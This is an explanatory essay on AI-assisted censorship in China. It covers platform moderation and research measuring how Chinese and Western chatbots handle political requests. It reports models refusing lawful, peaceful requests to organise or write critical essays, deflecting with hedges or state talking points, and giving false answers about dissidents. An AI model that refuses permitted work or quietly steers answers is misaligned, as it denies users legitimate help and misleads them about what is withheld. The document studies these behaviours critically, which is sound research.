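Chinese platforms already use AI to moderate what people write, though it is hard to tell how many decisions are left to it. According to Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, WeChat, Weibo and Douyin first scan text, pictures and video with AI, and human reviewers make the final judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases.

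Law's main example is a private message. After the microphone incident at the Beijing parade in September 2025, a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from their phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase and found that WeChat blocked it too. This is good evidence that automatic censorship reaches private conversations, but it does little to show that a language model was involved, since a keyword filter could have done the same.

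Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* describes a more revealing leaked dataset, which contains 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that instruct a language model how to classify and rank sensitive material. The 38 categories range from culture and sports to politically controversial subjects. Somebody has evidently built the kind of system the argument predicts. However, nobody has established where the dataset came from, and its main purpose seems to be classifying public opinion, which officials might do to follow a discussion as well as to delete it.

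Companies were still hiring human moderators in 2025. More than half a million Americans joined the Chinese app RedNote over two days in January to protest a planned US ban on TikTok, and RedNote began recruiting English-speaking moderators through outsourcing firms. It was still looking for them in May, Batke and Edelson report, although language models could already read English well. On Weibo, human moderators picked out the sensitive posts that were attracting the most attention. An analyst who monitors the platform told Batke and Edelson that only 2% to 3% of the posts she followed disappeared. Her sample was not representative, and it excluded posts Weibo had blocked before publication.

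Batke and Edelson think that Chinese censors aim to be good enough most of the time, and that this often favours simple tools. In November 2021, for instance, the Great Firewall began to block fully encrypted traffic using a few crude rules, such as one based on the share of human-readable characters. On this view, censors will adopt AI where simpler methods fail, and many will keep using those methods elsewhere.

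Evidence about poorer states is thinner still. Law describes leaked documents, analysed by the research group InterSecLab, on the export of Chinese surveillance and censorship technology. The exported systems use AI to flag suspicious users and traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity. Pan points out that a government that relies on another country's model could lose access to it. That danger is smaller with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese developers release their models this way.

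### Whether deletion prevents protest

King, Pan and Roberts measured what censors targeted, but not whether deleting posts stopped anyone from protesting. Their studies are therefore better evidence that Chinese officials fear coordination than that censorship prevents it.

In January 2018, Zhang and Pan collected Weibo posts in real time and found 1,570 about real protests whose location they could identify. Censors later removed only 127 of them, or 8.1%. Without real-time collection, these removals would have erased 67 of the 971 events in the sample from the record.

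This seems to conflict with the 2013 study, in which censors deleted about 80% of the posts on three collective action events. Zhang and Pan's explanation is that censors act when an event sets off a burst of discussion and ignore protests that few people mention. Their system found an average of about two posts per event. If they are right, China tolerated many small protests and the posts about them, and concentrated on the few that might spread.

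In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) studied protests and strikes between 2009 and 2017 and found that, despite strict censorship, social media had a sizeable effect on how far they spread from city to city, and that it also spread protest from one cause to another. AI might prevent some of the spread that human censors did not. Yet the Communist Party stayed in power throughout those years, so a government can survive a good deal of the coordination that the argument treats as a threat. Deleting posts also does little about palace coups, the other main danger to authoritarian rulers that Karpa and colleagues mention.

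A government with a cheap and accurate model could find every post about a small protest and leave them all online as an early warning, so it might not delete more than before. The cost of having people read posts used to limit both deletion and monitoring, and AI lowers that cost.

AI has limited room to make deletion faster. Human censors already made most of their deletions within a day, and on Weibo they made nearly 30% within 5 to 30 minutes, according to research that Shaar and colleagues cite. Reaching more places at lower cost therefore probably matters more than speed. Speed could matter more in review before publication, because a model, unlike the keyword software of 2013, could assess a post in context before anyone else sees it. Researchers could not then repeat the 2013 study, which collected posts before censors deleted them, because the blocked posts would never appear.

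### The authoritarian data problem

Repression may also spoil the data that a censor's AI learns from. Yang and Roberts (2023) named this problem in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. People who fear punishment keep their opinions to themselves or express them in code, so a government that represses speech has few honest examples of the speech it wants to catch. This works against the feedback loop that Karpa and colleagues expect, because surveillance can collect plenty of data on faces and movements but none on complaints that people were too afraid to write.

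Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Eddie Yang tested the idea with 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score political sensitivity. The model's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. Governments most need their censors in a crisis, but Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that the drop was larger at such times, when people say what they really think.

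Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly, because they contained the kind of language that people in China avoid, while adding more posts from censored platforms hardly helped. Law stresses that the imported data made up for only part of the loss, partly because people abroad write about politics differently.

The Twitter result suggests that the problem is much less severe for newer models. Yang's experiment tested one company's sensitivity model, whereas a general language model has usually learned from text from around the world, much of it uncensored, before any censor uses it. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. That seems right for more data of the same kind, but the experiment showed that different data helps.

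Chinese developers may be unable to take full advantage of this. Since 2023, China's rules for generative AI services have required training data from "lawful sources", which Global Voices takes to exclude censored material, though the rules may not cover a tool used only for moderation. Such a restriction could change the associations a model learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one set of word representations on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two differed markedly in the adjectives they associated with democracy, freedom and collective action. A model that has learned mostly from censored text may misread the posts it is supposed to catch, and one trained to avoid politics may refuse to classify them.

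Coded speech is also hard to censor because it keeps changing. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any signal the authorities rely on loses its value once people learn to avoid it, so the model is always out of date. Language models shorten the delay because an operator can describe a new pun in a sentence, whereas older classifiers needed a fresh set of labelled examples for each one. But someone still has to notice the pun first, and a few hours may be enough for a crowd to gather.

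In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. A model can flag pictures of people holding blank paper as soon as someone tells it what they mean, so Law goes too far in citing the sheets as proof that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". The protesters still gained some time, and they made censorship clumsier, because there are many innocent pictures of blank paper.

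Pan instead attributes the backlash to lockdowns that had disrupted daily life for a large part of the population. People knew from their own experience, without social media, that they were confined to their homes. On 7 December the government announced the broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained some protesters and suppressed public discussion of what they had done.

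## Whether AI models made in China draw the same line

Deleting a post removes something a person has already written, whereas a chatbot's refusal withholds help with something not yet written, such as a petition, a translation or a speech. Engineers use the word "guardrail" for the rule or safeguard that determines when a model refuses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a guardrail applies to every request, however the user words it, and so reaches everyday tasks that platform censors never touched. A refusal is also much harder to observe than a deletion, because only the user who made the request sees it. To find out what a model refuses, researchers have to submit requests to it themselves.

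### What the Chinese rules require

China extended delegated censorship to chatbots with its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to adhere to "core socialist values" and bars them from inciting subversion of state power (translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Article 17 requires a service with "the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment before its public release. That phrase recalls the censors' worry about crowds, but it determines which services need an assessment, not which requests they must refuse.

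The details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or plainly invite illegal content, and answer all others. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

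CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that a company must submit 2,000 test questions to win approval. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. That limit should discourage blanket caution, but CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse innocent questions that touch on sensitive subjects.

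The regulator also intervenes after approval. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator had companies change their models and improve the software that blocks politically sensitive content.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan, a co-author of the 2013 study, and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. Some concerned protests that censors had suppressed on social media. Others came from Human Rights Watch reports, or from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

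The Chinese models were also completely wrong more often, in 8% to 22% of their answers, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

A model trained on censored text might know less about such people. Pan and Xu doubt that this explains the whole gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models, because switching from Chinese to English changed each model's rate by far less than that gap. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were just worse. This is weaker evidence against the effect of censored training data, which would lack the sensitive subjects in particular. Still, ignorance seems a better explanation for a wrong answer than for a refusal.

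ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect. This suggests that regulation may make models refuse more, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, and Pan and Xu don't treat a single model as proof. They also did not vary whether a question involved criticism or organising, so their results cannot show whether the models follow the rule that King and colleagues found in 2013.

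### A direct test of the 2013 distinction

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment around that rule. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wants to do something lawful and peaceful. The requests covered 18 policy topics, from the minimum wage to campus speech, and each topic came in 12 versions that varied three things:

- **collective action potential:** the user wants either to organise other people or to write something alone;
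- **valence:** the user supports or opposes the government's policy;
- **country:** the cities are in China, in a foreign democracy or invented.

In one version, the user asks for help recruiting residents of Chongqing and Changsha to sit quietly with placards at the same time, in support of the government's campus speech guidelines. In another, the user wants to write a newspaper essay about the same guidelines. When the researchers moved a request from one country to another, they changed only the names of the cities and the government.

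They gave the requests to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four American ones and two small open-weight models. Two AI reviewers judged whether each response was a refusal, and their verdicts closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the requests to organise and 32.6% of the requests to state an opinion. The table shows how these rates, averaged over all the countries, varied with valence.

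| What the user wants | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| To state an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| To organise others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The left-hand column is the best evidence that the models partly follow the 2013 rule. Among requests that supported the government, the models refused those that involved organising 30 points more often than those that did not. A guardrail meant only to protect the government's reputation would not need to block a rally in its favour.

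Liu and colleagues classified what the user was trying to do, whereas the original study by King and colleagues classified events. The new experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model treats someone who only wants to know what happened at a protest.

Part of the effect may also come from caution about organising of any kind. Among 12 non-political requests, such as help with a charity book drive, the Chinese models refused the organising versions about 8 percentage points more often. Subtracting this leaves roughly 19 points specific to politics. That remainder is uncertain because there were only four models, and it was not statistically significant in a test that allowed for differences between them (p = 0.26).

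Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek (−2), so an average across the four describes none of them very well.

### Almost everything about China

The country a request concerned affected the Chinese models' refusals more than whether the request involved organising. The models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about invented towns. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels for petitions in Chinese cities.

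The models refused 86.1% of all requests about China, so they cannot have treated organising and opinion very differently there. Half of those requests involved organising. Even if the models refused all of that half, they must also have refused at least 72% of the other half. The distinction was much clearer for requests about other countries, where the published rates imply that the models refused at least 39% of requests to organise and at most 13% of the rest.

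In 2013, censors deleted only about 10% of critical posts on policy or news, whereas Chinese models refused 42% of critical requests that involved no organising. That average includes essays about other countries. For essays critical of policy in China, the same calculation gives at least 73%. King and colleagues found no significant difference in censorship between posts that supported the government and posts that criticised it, but opposing the government raised the models' refusals by 15 points on its own.

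Most of the models could recognise the distinction, though they failed to apply it. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese only to label the requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of those that did not involve organising. Doubao often refused to label requests, and nearly all the ones it refused concerned political organising in China.

Liu and colleagues argue that such broad censorship deprives a ruler of the information that tolerated criticism provides. The argument is sound for complaints that people would have published with a chatbot's help. But the loss is probably smaller than it sounds, because a user who is refused can still write the complaint alone, and the company that runs the chatbot has a record of the request.

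### Why the models refuse so much

Since the models can distinguish criticism from organising, Liu and colleagues consider other explanations for the broad refusals. Developers may make their models refuse broadly because they risk far more from a forbidden answer than from a needless refusal. Safety training against real harms may also have made the models refuse political requests. Or the models may have learned the state's view from their training data.

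Spillover alone fits the results poorly, because general caution would not explain why a petition was acceptable in Canada but unacceptable in China. There is good evidence that training data can change a model's politics. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that after researchers gave a Meta model further training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, it produced a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. But that comparison measured how favourable the answers were, and a model can be favourable to Beijing without refusing anything. Precaution by developers seems the most likely main cause, though nobody outside the companies has seen the decisions that would confirm it.

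Chinese regulation alone is harder to blame because the American models also refused requests to organise more often than requests to state an opinion. The gap was 14.5 percentage points for the American models and 27.1 for the Chinese ones. The American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and none about foreign democracies. Organising raised their refusals by about 22 points when the user opposed the government, but only 7 when the user supported it. For the Chinese models, organising raised refusals at least as much when the user supported the government as when the user opposed it, which is what the 2013 rule would predict.

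Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests more than their general caution would explain. They compared requests for help with political abuses, such as rigging an election, with non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for the political requests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243) and vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

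Companies in the two countries differ in their data, methods and customers as well as in the laws they obey, so the design cannot show that regulation caused any of these patterns. Many of the refusals also disappeared when the request was reworded, so they are friction rather than a complete barrier.

### Answers that avoid the question

The main results come from requests in English. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the organising effect was almost the same, at 29 points, but the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18. Part of the drop occurred because the models deflected some requests instead of refusing them, by hedging heavily or steering the user towards official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widens the Chinese-language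 gap to 32 points, so counting only refusals would make the models look more open than they are.

Deflection also affects questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models about 36 other countries. Kimi's answer to a question about Australia's view of the international order contained one sentence on Australia, followed by praise for the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On the ten topics with the most such answers, material about China substantially displaced discussion of the country in question in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers. An AI model scored the answers. CEIAS reached the models through a reseller, so users of the companies' own apps may get different answers.

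Deflection may be replacing refusal. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that interpret images. Open refusals fell from one generation to the next, while descriptions that advanced the government's account became more common. The newer models were also somewhat larger, which could account for part of the change. If the trend is real, users will have fewer signs that a model has withheld anything.

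### Filters around the model

A Chinese chat service can censor an answer even if the underlying model would give it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five services in March 2025 with 80 sensitive questions, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese. They read the traffic between their own browser and each service to see where the blocking happened. All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after generation, and three also blocked after a web search. When the researchers asked who leads China, for example, Qwen named Xi Jinping, and the service then replaced the answer on the screen with a content warning.

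Filters on questions behaved almost identically in every trial. Filters on answers were much less consistent. Services blocked an answer at least once in 349 cases, but in all five trials in only 29 of them. A model words its answer differently each time, so the same question may trigger the answer filter in one trial and not in another.

Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14. Yet Doubao was the strictest of the four Chinese models in Liu's experiment. The two teams used different questions and versions, but the contrast suggests that some companies rely on filters and others on the model itself. The choice matters abroad because a downloaded model keeps the restrictions it learned in training but not the filters on the company's servers. DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when researchers ran it on their own machines, according to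 CEIAS's summary of the R1dacted study.

### Western models and foreign leaders

Chatbots from companies outside China also censor. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) found refusals and selective omissions about political figures across 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. These were mostly tailored to each provider's home audience.

Some Western models nevertheless refuse to criticize foreign rulers. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models, eight of them American, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. It sent the requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, including China and Thailand, compared with 14% of those about five countries that do not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers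 requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping.

Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which resembles the organising effect Liu and colleagues found. The Board could not establish why. A model may have learned from its training data that criticism of certain rulers is dangerous, or its developer may have taught it to avoid putting users at risk. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about the restrictive countries and none about the others, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% and 4% respectively. A refusal to criticise Xi by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model's developer was obeying Chinese law.
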